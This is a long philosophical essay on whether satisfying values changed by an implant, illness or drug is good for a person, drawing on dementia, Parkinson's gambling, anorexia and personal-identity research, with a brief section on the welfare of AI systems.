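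Ada's old life seems to have suited her emotional nature. Whether gambling suits it now depends on what the implant did. If her old warmth would return as soon as a surgeon switched the device off, we might say that her original nature is still there and her present happiness doesn't reflect it. If the device has rebuilt her emotional responses, gambling suits her new nature, and we would have to explain why her old one should still count. So more thorough corruption makes it harder to call her happiness inauthentic, just as it made it harder for Heathwood to say that her desires conflict.

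### Goods that leave Ada cold

The usual objection to outside measures is that something can be good for a person only if it engages her in some way, a requirement called resonance. Ada's relatives might keep her away from the machines and make her live as she used to, having dinner with her daughter, playing in a quartet and reading good books. She might find all of it worthless and never come to like it. If the items on a list benefit people whatever they feel, her relatives would still have given her an excellent life. Hurka describes the general problem that a purely objective theory implies a life can be extremely good even if it contains no pleasure and no fulfilled desire.

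This is a strong objection to forcing the old activities on Ada as she is now. It is weaker against the claim that the implant harmed her, because the goods of her life without the implant would have engaged her. Even if something must engage a person to benefit her, it doesn't follow that losing it is bad for her only if she minds.

Thomas Nagel's essay *Death* (1970) gives the best-known example of a loss that the victim doesn't mind. An intelligent adult suffers a brain injury that leaves him with the mind of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies his few remaining desires. Nagel thinks this is a terrible misfortune for the man, even though he is perfectly happy, because of the contrast between his condition and the life he could have had. Ada keeps far more of her mind than Nagel's patient does, but she too has lost the ability to care about most of what she could have had. If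 that loss is a harm in itself, her indifference doesn't show that she is unharmed, because it is part of the harm. A desire theorist might reply that she still cares intensely, only about something else. To answer him, we have to say that caring about a daughter is better for her than caring about slot machines.

Fletcher defends his list differently. Every item on it includes a favourable attitude. Friendship requires affection, and achievement requires an aim. Ada feels no affection when the relatives seat her beside her daughter, so on his account this isn't friendship, and she gets no benefit from the dinners. This also explains how the implant took the friendship from her without physically separating them.

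Woodard's *Hybrid Theories* explains why this may not satisfy everyone. Other lists include goods that involve no such attitude, such as the knowledge on Finnis's list. Ada's knowledge that her daughter is lonely may count as a good for her even though she has no interest in it. Someone could also have an attitude without valuing the good it belongs to, as when a happy person sets no value on happiness.

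Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, argues that the objection conflates several ideas. One is that nothing can benefit a person who is alienated from it. Alwood thinks every theory has to reject this. He imagines John, who is convinced that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. When John gets something ordinary that he wanted, he insists it didn't benefit him. If a desire theory is correct, John is mistaken, and someone who always makes this mistake is alienated from his own good. So desire theorists can't use this idea against objective list theories.

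Another version rules out benefits that a person feels nothing about. Alwood thinks people who reject desire theories can accept this, particularly hedonists who regard pleasure as a quality of experience. Ada would then benefit from the games she enjoys but not from the forced dinners. But this version would also exclude any listed good that she doesn't feel, so it favours pleasure over longer lists of goods.

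A defender of lists could also say that a good need only resonate with a person's uncorrupted concerns. Railton's own version already allows some correction of a person's attitudes, and Ada's daughter would certainly resonate with her earlier concerns. But this reply works only if those concerns still have authority now that she has lost them. The girl who never cared about anything but slot machines also has no earlier concerns to appeal to.

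### Requiring both the object and the attitude

A theory of well-being could require both that a person's life contain worthwhile things and that she care about them. Derek Parfit suggested in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that hedonists and list theorists might each have seen half of the truth. On this proposal, well-being consists in having such things as knowledge, love and the awareness of beauty while strongly wanting them. In Shelly Kagan's version, a person is well off if and only if her life contains objective goods and she enjoys having them. Woodard groups these views with Joseph Raz's, on which well-being consists in the successful pursuit of worthwhile goals.

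On a theory of this kind, Ada's unchanged life is the best of the three, because it is the only one in which she would have worthwhile things and care about them. In the gambling life she is enthusiastic about something of little worth, and at the forced dinners she has something worthwhile but doesn't care about it.

Hooker doubts that both conditions are necessary. In an example that Woodard quotes, Ajay is already pursuing worthwhile goals with some success when someone introduces him to a drink that he then savours every night before bed. Hooker thinks this makes Ajay's life slightly better, although the pleasure has nothing to do with his goals. If he is right, Ada's delight in her games must be worth something too. Woodard replies that defenders of the mixed view can reject Hooker's judgment, as hedonists reject the judgment that unenjoyed achievements are good for people. They can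 also weaken the view. Susan Wolf, for example, allows that enthusiasm and worthwhile activity each have some value alone, but thinks they have more when a person is enthusiastic about a worthwhile activity.

On the weaker view, either life could be better for Ada, because enough delight in gambling might outweigh the extra value of the unchanged life. On the stricter view, the unchanged life is better for her however much she enjoys gambling, but this view implies that her enjoyment does her no good at all.

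Hurka argues that these theories are less of a compromise than they look. If someone reads a poem while enjoying a piece of chocolate, nobody thinks the pleasure and the poem combine into something better, because the pleasure is not pleasure *in* the poem. Likewise, if a surgeon adjusted Ada's implant to give her a jolt of pleasure whenever her daughter came into the room, Ada would not be enjoying her daughter.

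On Hurka's analysis, pleasure in an object adds value only because it is fitting, which means that it suits the object's worth. Whether an attitude is fitting doesn't depend on what the person thinks of it. Hurka concludes that the part of the theory that seemed to come from the person's own attitudes also rests on an objective standard.

He also points out that painful attitudes can be fitting. People may feel shame at a malicious desire, or regret at failing in an important project, and a theory of this kind could count such feelings as adding some good to their lives. In the variant where Ada hates gambling, she scores −5 by her own values, compared with 9 in the original case. But her regret about her daughter fits what has happened, so on such a theory she has one good that contented Ada lacks, though it need not be large enough to make up for her misery.

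### Weighting desires by how fitting they are

The desire machine is a surgery that makes a person want whatever happens, and Forrester's solution to it also relies on fittingness. *The Desire Machine* compares desire with fear, which is fitting when its object is dangerous, and with belief, which is fitting when it is true. Forrester thinks that to desire something is to represent it as good, so a desire is fitting to the extent that its object is desirable. The more fitting a desire is, the more its satisfaction adds to a person's well-being. After the surgery, a person would want every injustice in the world to happen as it does, and satisfying such a desire adds little or nothing to their well-being.

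For Ada, the calculation is the same as when we discounted her love of gambling for its history. If the unchanged life has a weight of 1, the gambling life is worse for her whenever its weight is below two-thirds. But here the discount depends on what the agent loves. Friendship is worth wanting however the generous miser came to want it, so he keeps his full score.

The threshold depends on how enthusiastic the implant makes her. If she scored the gambling life 18, its weight would have to be below one-third, and if she scored it 60, below one-tenth. With any weight above zero, a strong enough craving will make the gambling life score higher. The desire machine raises the same difficulty through the number of desires it satisfies. A thousand satisfied desires, each with an intensity of 1 and a weight of 0.01, add up to 10, which is more than Ada's 6. Forrester expects the weighted total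 to be lower after the surgery, but that isn't guaranteed unless many of the new desires get no weight or their total contribution is limited.

The weights, like the earlier discount, don't solve the scale problem and can't make a positive score negative. To imply, as Ada's prior values do, that the gambling life is very bad for her, the theory would have to include things that are bad for people. Fletcher acknowledges that his list covers only the positive side of well-being.

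The harder problem is what determines the weights. Forrester allows them to differ between individuals. Dog food, for example, is desirable for a dog but not for its owner. He therefore calls his theory only a partial departure from the view that a person's attitudes determine her good. But we then need to know which facts about Ada determine the weight of gambling. If her present tastes can make gambling desirable for her, it may deserve a weight of 1. If the relevant fact is that she is human, the weight depends on something like Kraut's account of what is good for humans.

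Ada's concerns still matter in this theory. Nothing benefits her unless she wants it, and if the cello and painting are equally worth wanting, her concerns determine which benefits her more. But in the hard case she strongly favours whichever life she leads, so the verdict depends on the standard of fittingness, and changing the weight from 0.7 to 0.6 reverses it. A theorist who chose the weight by first asking which life was better for her would be assuming the answer that the theory is supposed to provide.

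### Agents unlike us

Philosophers test their lists mainly on human lives, and the results may not carry over to other creatures. Most octopuses live alone, so if friendship is on the list for everyone, even a healthy octopus lacks one of the main goods. Eden Lin argued in *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018) that the same theory of welfare must be true of every individual that can be better or worse off. A list theorist who agrees has to accept this result, remove friendship from the list, or describe the good so broadly that an octopus can have some of it.

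In *Justice for Animals* (2023), Nussbaum extends her approach to animals by looking at the form of life characteristic of each species. A parrot that has spent years alone in a cage may stop seeking company. Its wants are then easy to satisfy, but parrots are social birds, so by this standard it is missing something important. We can recognize this loss even though we can't ask the parrot what it used to value. Kraut's account works similarly, since he applies the idea of flourishing to all living things.

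Artificial agents belong to no species, but Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that, on a wide range of theories of mind and well-being, some existing systems already have well-being. They think a system could have it without being conscious, which hedonists and many others deny. If a system can have beliefs and goals, it may also be capable of knowledge and achievement, which many objective-list theories count as goods.

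But if someone replaced such a system's goals, as the implant replaced Ada's, the system might know as much as before and succeed as often at its new goals. A list containing only those two goods would then show no loss. To say that the change damaged the system's nature, we would need to know what its nature is. The designers' purpose is one candidate, but serving a purpose need not be good for the thing that serves it. Opening bottles well makes a corkscrew useful to its owner but doesn't make the corkscrew better off, because nothing is good or bad for a corkscrew.

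Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung, in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), tried both kinds of measure on language models. They compared the models' stated preferences with their choices in a virtual environment and found that the two often agreed. They also gave the models a questionnaire about things psychologists count as part of human well-being, such as autonomy and purpose in life. The answers shifted when the researchers changed the prompts in ways that should have made no difference. Tagliabue and Dung remain uncertain whether any of these methods measures welfare.

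Asking a model whether it approves of its own values has a further weakness, because its developers trained it to have them. In 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. The company acknowledges that training Claude on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it, and so does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right. An outside measure would not rely on the model's approval. But a hedonist would first need evidence that the model feels anything, and a list theorist would need a reason to think that what is good for human beings is also good for the model.

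## Patients whose values were changed by illness or treatment

Ada's implant replaces her values but leaves her memory, reasoning and health as they were. Real illnesses and treatments may take away abilities as well as values, and they usually leave some old concerns in place. This makes real patients harder to score than Ada. But doctors can sometimes reverse the changes, which lets us ask the same person what she wants in more than one state.

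### Margo

In 1991, the medical student Andrew Firlik described a 55-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She liked to sit with a mystery novel, though her place in it jumped from day to day, and she painted much the same picture in every art class. *Losing persons* quotes Firlik's description of her as "undeniably one of the happiest people I have known".

Ronald Dworkin made Margo's case famous in *Life's Dominion* (1993) by adding a hypothetical advance directive. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences* explains that he imagined Margo signing it while still competent, in case she developed Alzheimer's. In it, she instructed doctors to leave any other serious disease untreated, or even to kill her. Margo now enjoys a life that her earlier self did not want to live.

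Dworkin analysed the conflict by distinguishing experiential interests from critical interests. Experiential interests are interests in having good experiences, such as eating when hungry or sitting by a heater on a cold day. Critical interests include the plans that give a life its overall shape, and *Eudaimonia and well-being* stresses that they can concern the person's life as a whole. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* points out that the two kinds can diverge, because friendships and projects may require sacrifice and cause pain and still give a life its meaning.

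Margo's experiential interests favour keeping her alive. Dworkin thought her critical interests did not. He thought these had survived her illness, because she had wanted her whole life to go a certain way, and these years are part of it whether or not she remembers wanting that. He also thought she could no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so she had no newer view to set against the old one.

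This explains why values Ada no longer holds should have any authority, which discounting her current values did not. If her prior values were about her whole life, including its later years, they are not out of date merely because those years have arrived. But Ada, unlike Margo, may have a new opinion about how her life should go. Dworkin can set that opinion aside only because his endorsement constraint excludes approval produced by brainwashing. Once that opinion is set aside, her position resembles Margo's and the −8 still applies.

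The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argued that decisions for an incompetent patient should rest on a systematic assessment of the interests the patient has now. Dignity, privacy and bodily integrity may be essential to the well-being of an average competent adult, but she thought it made no sense to assume that they affect a patient who can no longer understand them. Following an advance directive could then seriously harm such a patient. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape, and pointed out that people sign advance directives with little idea of what living with dementia would be like.

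Her doubt about whether Margo's earlier preferences were well informed is a reason to correct those preferences, not to ignore them. Meeting a patient as cheerful as Margo might change the mind of someone who feared dementia because she expected constant distress, but it might not reassure someone who feared ending her life unable to recognise her children.

Part of the dispute disappears if we evaluate periods of a life separately from the whole life, as Bykvist does. Dresser can be right that Margo's present years are good for her, while Dworkin is right that they make her life as a whole worse by the standard she set for it. Both could accept this and still disagree about whether her present years or her whole life matters more in deciding whether to treat her pneumonia.

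### Patients who can still value things

Agnieszka Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) challenged an assumption shared by Dworkin and Dresser that patients with dementia soon have only experiential interests. She argued that people can value something without being able to survey their lives. It is enough that they think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, or that their sense of their own worth depends on it, and neither requires much memory.

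One of Jaworska's examples is a patient known as Dr. B, whom the psychologist Steven Sabat met at a day centre. Dr. B thought taking part in Sabat's research was important, and dismissed the centre's games and activities as filler. He judged the two by a standard, not just by which was more pleasant. If Jaworska is right, patients like him have current critical interests, and Dworkin's reason for deferring to their earlier ones does not apply. It may still apply to Margo, if she has lost the capacity to value anything.

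Jaworska's test is useful outside dementia because it separates a loss of values from a change of values. In the original case, Ada passes the test, since she would think it a mistake to stop caring about the machines. On Jaworska's argument, then, Ada's present values have a standing that Margo's contentment may lack. Suppose instead that the implant had left Ada wanting the next game as a tired person wants to sit down, without thinking it worth wanting. Then her interests in gambling would be only experiential, and no present value of hers would compete with her earlier opinion of her life.

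### Gambling caused by a drug

Ada's new passion has a close medical parallel. Parkinson's disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to control movement and to learn from rewards. Drugs called dopamine agonists imitate dopamine and help patients move, but some patients who take them start to gamble.

HealthDay's *Parkinson's Drugs Tied to Gambling Addiction* (2003) covered an early series in which researchers found nine pathological gamblers among more than 1,000 patients. None of the nine reported an earlier gambling problem. In *Pathological gambling caused by drugs used to treat Parkinson disease* (2005), Dodd, Klos and colleagues described 11 patients from their own clinic, all taking ordinary doses of a dopamine agonist. Seven began gambling pathologically within three months of starting the drug or increasing the dose. The other four developed the problem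 after longer on the drug, and their gambling stopped when they came off it. Four of the 11 had never gambled before, according to LabMedica's *Drugs Trigger Compulsive Gambling* (2005). Scientific American reported losses of $100,000 or more and one broken marriage.

A series of 11 patients can't show how common the problem is. For that, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues carried out the DOMINION survey of 3,090 patients. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* explains that they selected patients at random during routine visits to specialist centres in the United States and Canada, and interviewed them about four disorders. A drug manufacturer supported the work. MDedge gave these figures from the conference poster:

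| Current disorder | Patients on an agonist | Patients not on an agonist |
|---|---|---|
| **Any of the four** | 17% | 7% |
| **Pathological gambling** | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| **Compulsive sexual behaviour** | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| **Compulsive buying** | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| **Binge eating** | 5.6% | 1.7% |

Later studies in Europe found a similar pattern. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found such disorders in 15.4% of 253 patients in Luxembourg who were taking agonists and 6.9% of 217 who were not. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study* surveyed patients about a broader range of behaviours, including excessive hobbies, and about 45% reported at least one.

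These comparisons do not prove that the drugs are the cause, since doctors do not prescribe them at random. Withdrawal provides better evidence. Eugenia Mamikonyan and colleagues (2008) followed up 15 patients with such disorders and found that 12 had stopped the agonist or greatly reduced it. All 12 reported at least some improvement, and ten no longer met the criteria for a disorder. But Kon, Ueno and colleagues (2018), in *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, found only four earlier reports on how often the behaviour persists or goes away. Stopping can also bring back motor symptoms. Lu, Xun and Wang, in *Pathological gambling in a patient on piribedil*, describe a patient who began to shake and walk unsteadily again without the drug and needed two others to control his symptoms.

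The patients agreed to take an agonist for its effect on their movement, and few would have accepted the gambling if they had foreseen it. So the change can meet both conditions for corruption if it altered a terminal value, which is doubtful for many of them. One of the Mayo Clinic doctors told LabMedica that patients would "sheepishly admit" to gambling too much. People who are ashamed of their gambling and still care about the money and the marriage are like the Ada who hates her gambling life. Stopping is better for them in both rows of their grid. Their cases show that a drug can produce a strong craving within weeks, but they provide little evidence about someone who comes to regard gambling as the point of her life.

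The drug may also act on tendencies the patient already had. In the Spanish study *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, 12.7% of 613 patients had an impulse control disorder, compared with 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson's. The affected patients were more likely than other patients to have had such a disorder before, or to have had an impulsive personality, so calling their craving foreign would be too simple.

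We can't tell whether satisfying a value is good for a patient just from the fact that the value depends on a drug. If a craving fades when a patient stops taking a drug, this shows that the drug was sustaining the craving, but not that the patient's real values have returned. An antidepressant may sustain a patient's interest in her children, and if she loses that interest when she stops taking the tablets, few people would say that indifference was her real attitude all along.

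### A choice made with the stimulator off

Some patients with advanced Parkinson's have electrodes implanted in the subthalamic nucleus, a small region of the brain. Stimulation there can restore movement, but it can also affect mood. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* lists mania among the more common psychiatric complications.

In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported the case of a 62-year-old Dutch man whose stimulator made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and mood-stabilising drugs did not help. When his doctors turned the stimulation down, the mania stopped, but he could not get out of bed. No setting gave him both movement and a stable mood. He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed but barely able to move, or in a psychiatric hospital, able to move but manic. The doctors judged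 him competent to decide while the stimulation was off, and when they asked him then, he chose to have it on.

His doctors could bring back his earlier point of view and consult it, which nobody can do for most people whose values change. He had also lived in both conditions, so he came about as close as a real person can to the advisor that Rosati thought impossible. If he also wanted the stimulator on while he was manic, as seems likely, he preferred the same option in both states, and Bykvist's principle of Dominance implies that that option was better for him.

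However, his choice does not show that mania was good for him. He accepted the mania so that he could move, and nothing suggests that he would have wanted it if he could have moved without it. Because he accepted the change in advance, any values the mania gave him were not corrupted in the sense used here.

It is also unclear why his judgment with the stimulator off should count for more. Mania impairs judgment, but so may lying helpless in bed, which could make almost anything else seem better. Switching the stimulator off removed its influence on his preferences but exposed him to the effects of untreated Parkinson's disease, so it did not restore him to who he was before the illness.

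If Ada's implant had an off switch, consulting her in both states would not help, because she would prefer whichever state she was in.

### Thinness as a value

People with anorexia nervosa eat so little that they become dangerously thin, and many refuse treatment. In the early 2000s, the psychiatrist Jacinta Tan, with Tony Hope and Anne Stewart, interviewed ten patients aged 13 to 21, and eight sets of parents, about how the patients made decisions about treatment. The patients generally understood their illness and its risks, and could reason about them. But their priorities had changed, and some ranked being thin above health, friends or education. One said that she had not wanted to die, but that losing weight was the main thing.

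These patients are closer to the original Ada than most of the Parkinson's gamblers are. They already know that they might die, so telling them doesn't remove the desire. *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa* notes that some also come to regard the illness as part of who they are. But *Problems of Control* reports that participants in Tan's studies had great difficulty eating and accepting treatment even when they wanted to. Wanting to eat and being unable to is a conflict of desires, while seeing no reason to eat is a different ranking of what matters, and the same person may experience both in a single week.

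Tan and her colleagues called values that arise from the disorder "pathological values" and suggested that they can undermine a patient's competence to refuse treatment even when her reasoning is intact. Standard tests of competence assess understanding and reasoning, so they can miss such values. Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum, who developed the best-known test, replied in 2006 that it already covers the problem because it assesses whether patients appreciate that the facts apply to them. That seems right for a patient who believes that starvation won't harm her body, but assessing appreciation doesn't help with a patient who believes it will and cares more about her weight.

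Doctors are divided too. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, gave a case description to 53 physicians in Japan, 85 in the United Kingdom and 85 in the United States. In Japan, 23% thought that patients with anorexia lack the capacity to make appropriate decisions, compared with 32% in the United Kingdom and 35% in the United States. Physicians who thought capacity was impaired gave significantly more weight to pathological values.

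Critics object that the idea is circular. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* describes the charge that assessors presume patients lack capacity because of the diagnosis itself. If refusing food is a symptom of anorexia, and a refusal doesn't count when it is a symptom, then no patient with anorexia could ever competently refuse food. Elizabeth Barnes made a similar complaint about people who dismiss what disabled people say about their own lives.

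Tan can avoid the circle if she identifies the disorder by something other than the value in dispute. Starvation affects mood, sleep and concentration, and doctors can measure it without asking what the patient cares about. If a patient's obsession with thinness grows as her weight falls and shrinks as she is fed, that is independent evidence that the illness sustains it. But this shows only where the value comes from. In 1998, Bruce Miller and colleagues described five patients who became painters as frontotemporal dementia damaged the front and sides of their brains. Their love of painting arose from a disorder as surely as a wish to be thin can, yet hardly anyone would discount the satisfaction it gave them. When people call thinness a pathological value and painting a late gift, they are relying partly on their own opinions of thinness and painting.

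Anorexia also makes it hard to say what a patient's prior values were, because it often begins in the early teens. A woman who falls ill at 13 and is still ill at 25 has only a child's values to return to. Her parents may remember a girl who loved swimming and wanted to be a vet, but many healthy women of 25 have also dropped the ambitions they had at 13.

### Whether the same person remains

Relatives of people with dementia often say that the patient is no longer the same person. If this were literally true of Ada, she would have ceased to exist during the operation, and a gambler who had never been a devoted mother would have woken up in her body. The 6 and the 9 would then belong to two different people, so we could not ask whether the implant had made Ada better off.

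Ethicists who write about dementia call this the personal identity problem, and *Navigating Dementia and Delirium* traces it to Derek Parfit's work on what makes someone the same person over time. *Demented patients and the quandaries of identity* presents one reading of Dresser, on which a patient with dementia is a different individual from the one who signed the directive, so the directive has no more authority over her than a stranger's would. But if Margo is someone new, the disease has killed one person and produced another, which is more than supporters of the argument usually want to claim. In Ada's case, whoever put in the implant would be guilty of something like murder, however happy the gambler is.

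Most theories do not go so far. Some hold that a person continues as long as her body or brain does. On psychological theories, she continues as long as there is an overlapping chain of memories, beliefs, intentions and traits. Ada remembers her daughter's birth and can still read music, so she survives on either kind of theory, although she has fewer psychological connections to her earlier self. Jeff McMahan argued in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) that people have less reason to care about their own future when those connections are weaker. Before the operation, then, Ada might reasonably have regarded the gambler's pleasures as only partly hers. But weak connections can't turn a good future into a bad one, so they don't explain her horror.

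Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied what makes patients seem like different people to those who know them. Through online support groups, they recruited 248 relatives and friends, about three-quarters of them partners of the patient. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, which mainly damages memory, and 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often reduces empathy and honesty. The other 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys control of the muscles. Strohminger and Nichols asked how far the patient still seemed the same, and how much the illness interfered with daily life. The average answers were as follows:

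| Question | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Do you still know who the patient is?** (1 to 5) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| **Is the patient the same person underneath?** (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| **Does the patient seem like a stranger?** (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| **How far does the illness impair daily functioning?** (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

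The three diseases disrupted daily life about equally, so severity does not explain the differences in the other rows. Participants also rated how much the patient had changed on 15 moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, and 15 other traits, such as curiosity and humour. In a statistical model covering all three diseases, moral change was by far the best predictor of how much the patient seemed like a different person, with a standardised effect of 0.73. Loss of language had a small effect, at 0.15. Memory loss, depression and change in the other traits had no measurable effect. Patients with more moral change also tended to have worse relationships with their relatives, and how much the patient seemed like a different person statistically accounted for that link.

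*Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* takes such findings as a challenge to theories that treat all psychological traits alike. The findings suggest that Ada's daughter would feel she had lost her mother, even though Ada's memory is perfect. But the participants were volunteers, they were recalling what the patient had been like about eight years earlier on average, and they were describing how someone seemed to them. A wife who calls her husband a stranger still visits him as her husband and doesn't think she is a widow. Her answer is good evidence of what she has lost, but it is evidence of what he has lost only if we assume that the part of him she misses is the part that matters most to his own good.

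### Finding the true self in changes we approve of

Many people would say that the devoted mother is the real Ada, and that the implant has hidden her. In experiments published in 2014, the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Joshua Knobe described people who had changed and asked participants whether the change reflected the person's "true self", meaning the deepest and most essential part of them, or a "surface self" learned from other people. Participants tended to attribute changes for the better to the true self, which may explain why many people would see the devoted mother as the real Ada.

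*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated two of these experiments with 803 Americans, compared with 130 and 201 in the originals. Each vignette described someone whose behaviour had changed. Half the participants read about a change in one direction, and half about its reverse. When the change was away from alcoholism, 267 of 408 people (65%) attributed it to the true self, compared with 139 of 395 (35%) when it was towards alcoholism. Across four good changes, participants chose the true self 2.72 times on average, compared with 2.14 times for four bad ones. The pattern held in six of the eight pairs of vignettes. There was no clear difference for a romantic partner, and the result was reversed for a boss.

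The other experiment used changes on which liberals and conservatives disagree. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far each change had let the person's true self emerge:

| Participants | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| **Liberals** (414) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| **Conservatives** (218) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Everyone read the same stories, with the same facts about the people in them. What differed was what the readers valued.

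This weakens one kind of evidence about Ada. Suppose someone argues that the implant must have harmed her because it covered up her true self. He may have noticed something about Ada, or he may just prefer motherhood to slot machines. The experiments suggest that if an implant had instead turned a gambler into a devoted mother, he would probably say it had brought out the mother she always was, as readers say of Scrooge, even if the devices, the refusals and the surgery were exactly alike. A judgment that changes when only the desirability of the outcome changes is poor evidence about which values are really hers, and it gives us no independent reason to prefer the ones we already liked.

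The finding is a problem for those who appeal to authenticity to reach the same verdict as list theorists without claiming that some things are better for people than others. It doesn't affect list theorists themselves, who say openly that friendship is better for people than gambling. It also doesn't affect the definition of corruption by cause and prior rejection, which counts both women's values as corrupted.

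It also raises a difficulty for Frankfurt's idea that people identify with the desires they approve of. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes cases in which someone rejects her own desire to do something good. People tend to see that desire as part of her true self anyway. They would probably say the same of Ada if she were ashamed of loving her daughter. That seems right, but they may think so because they consider the love good, not because they have worked out which attitude is hers.

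Strohminger, Knobe and Newman conclude in *The True Self* that the true self is a fiction, though perhaps a useful one. What people count as part of it depends on their own values, and people keep believing in it whatever the evidence, as when they insist that a thoroughly cruel man is good deep down. That conclusion goes beyond the experiments. People's values also influence which politicians they think are honest, but some politicians really are honest. *The True Self. Critique, Nature, and Method* adds that calling the true self subjective could mean that it is arbitrary, that it rests on an ungrounded choice, or that culture and biology shape it. The paper considers the last meaning the most likely. A self shaped by culture and biology can still be real. But anyone who appeals to Ada's true self has to say how we could detect it without consulting our own values.

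Judging welfare by pleasure does not entirely remove the problem. Prinzing, Earp and Knobe report in *The Roles of Judgments About Fittingness and the True Self* that people consider morally good agents happier than morally bad ones. An observer who disapproves of gambling may therefore doubt that Ada is really happy, and a hedonist who relied on such observers would underestimate how well she is doing.

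### Gratitude after treatment

Doctors who treat people against their will sometimes expect the patients to thank them later. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* lists "retrospective gratitude" as a theme in the literature on forced treatment, including a 2011 discussion by the physician Tomas Silber. Silber's discussion is a case study with commentary, so it can't show how common such gratitude is.

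Some direct evidence comes from Angela Guarda and colleagues (2007), who questioned 139 patients with eating disorders soon after they entered hospital and again two weeks later. At first, 46 thought they did not need to be there, but 20 of them had changed their minds by the second survey. In a later study, Tan and colleagues interviewed 29 young women who had had anorexia, and most accepted that compulsory treatment could be right when it was needed to save a life. Others look back less favourably, and the lived-experience response to "terminal anorexia" also draws on harm that treatment caused. People who died, or who avoided clinics after a bad experience, are unlikely to appear in any sample.

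Even if every recovered patient were grateful, their gratitude might not be evidence that treatment had benefited them, because a treatment that changes what people value may make them approve of it whether or not it did them any good. Suppose we think beforehand that a treatment is as likely as not to have benefited a patient. If 90% of patients are grateful when it has benefited them and 30% when it hasn't, learning that she is grateful raises the probability of benefit from 0.5 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. But if 90% would be grateful in either case, learning that she is grateful leaves the probability at 0.5.

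Ada is grateful for the implant, but she would be just as grateful if a surgeon removed it and restored her old values. Her gratitude can't show that both operations left her better off than the alternative, because each operation gives her the values by which she approves of it.

Regret after a change of state has the same weakness. *Prolonged DAWS in an RLS patient under severe relational stress* describes a man who took dopamine agonists for restless legs and suffered severe withdrawal when he stopped. During those months he repeatedly tried to contact someone who had been close to him. He later attributed this to withdrawal and poor impulse control rather than deliberate intent. He may well be right, but he reached that view in yet another state, after the distress that drove him had faded.

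Gratitude is better evidence when it rests on concerns that the treatment did not change. A patient with anorexia may have wanted throughout her illness to finish her degree and to stop frightening her sister. If she is grateful because she has now done both, she is judging the treatment by values she held before, during and after it. The patient who wanted to eat and couldn't also had such a concern, as did the Parkinson's patient who never stopped caring about his marriage while he gambled. We can ask most real patients about concerns of this kind, but Ada has none left.

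## Deciding for someone whose values have changed or may change

Even if we knew which life is better for Ada, we would still not know whether she should have refused the implant, or whether a surgeon may now remove it. The answers depend partly on who is deciding and whether they decide before or after the change.

### The Russian nobleman

If Ada had expected someone to change her values, she could have tried to limit what her later self could do. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he asks her to promise that she never will, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential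 to him, and that if he loses them she should think he has ceased to exist. In the later version in *Reasons and Persons*, the Russian calls the man he may become his "corrupted later self". This change fits the definition of corrupted values used here, as long as he can't control the loss of his ideals.

His ideals do fade, and he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit compares her to someone who has promised never to give a friend cigarettes. The friend can't cancel that promise by begging, because addiction clouds his judgment. But nothing clouds the husband's judgment, and most people think a person of sound mind can always release others from the promises they made to him. On this view, the wife can consider herself still bound only if the man asking is in some sense not the man she promised. Parfit thinks she could reasonably see it that way, by regarding her husband's life as a series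 of selves, much as historians divide a country's past into successive nations.

This way of thinking also creates a problem for the young man. Parfit notes that I can promise to help all your later selves, but it is doubtful that I can bind my own. If the middle-aged landowner is a different self, the young man has given away an estate that would have belonged to someone else.

We may also sympathize with the wife partly because keeping her promise helps the peasants. Suppose instead that the husband had been a snob when he was young, had arranged to leave his estates to a card club, and had made his wife promise never to revoke the gift. If he later became a socialist and wanted to give the land to the peasants, few people would want her to refuse out of loyalty to his younger self.

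Ada might have made her sister promise to have any such implant removed, whatever Ada said about it later. Her sister could then feel bound, as the Russian's wife does. Loyalty to the earlier Ada would give her a reason to act, as an executor has a reason to carry out a will, but the promise would not show that the operation was good for the Ada who now refuses it.

### Choosing an experience that will change one's values

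Suppose someone had offered Ada the implant instead of forcing it on her. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices of this kind in *Transformative Experience* (2014). In her best-known example, you have the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have already done it. They love their new lives and say you can't understand what it is like until you try. You find the idea of drinking blood disgusting, but you know you wouldn't afterwards.

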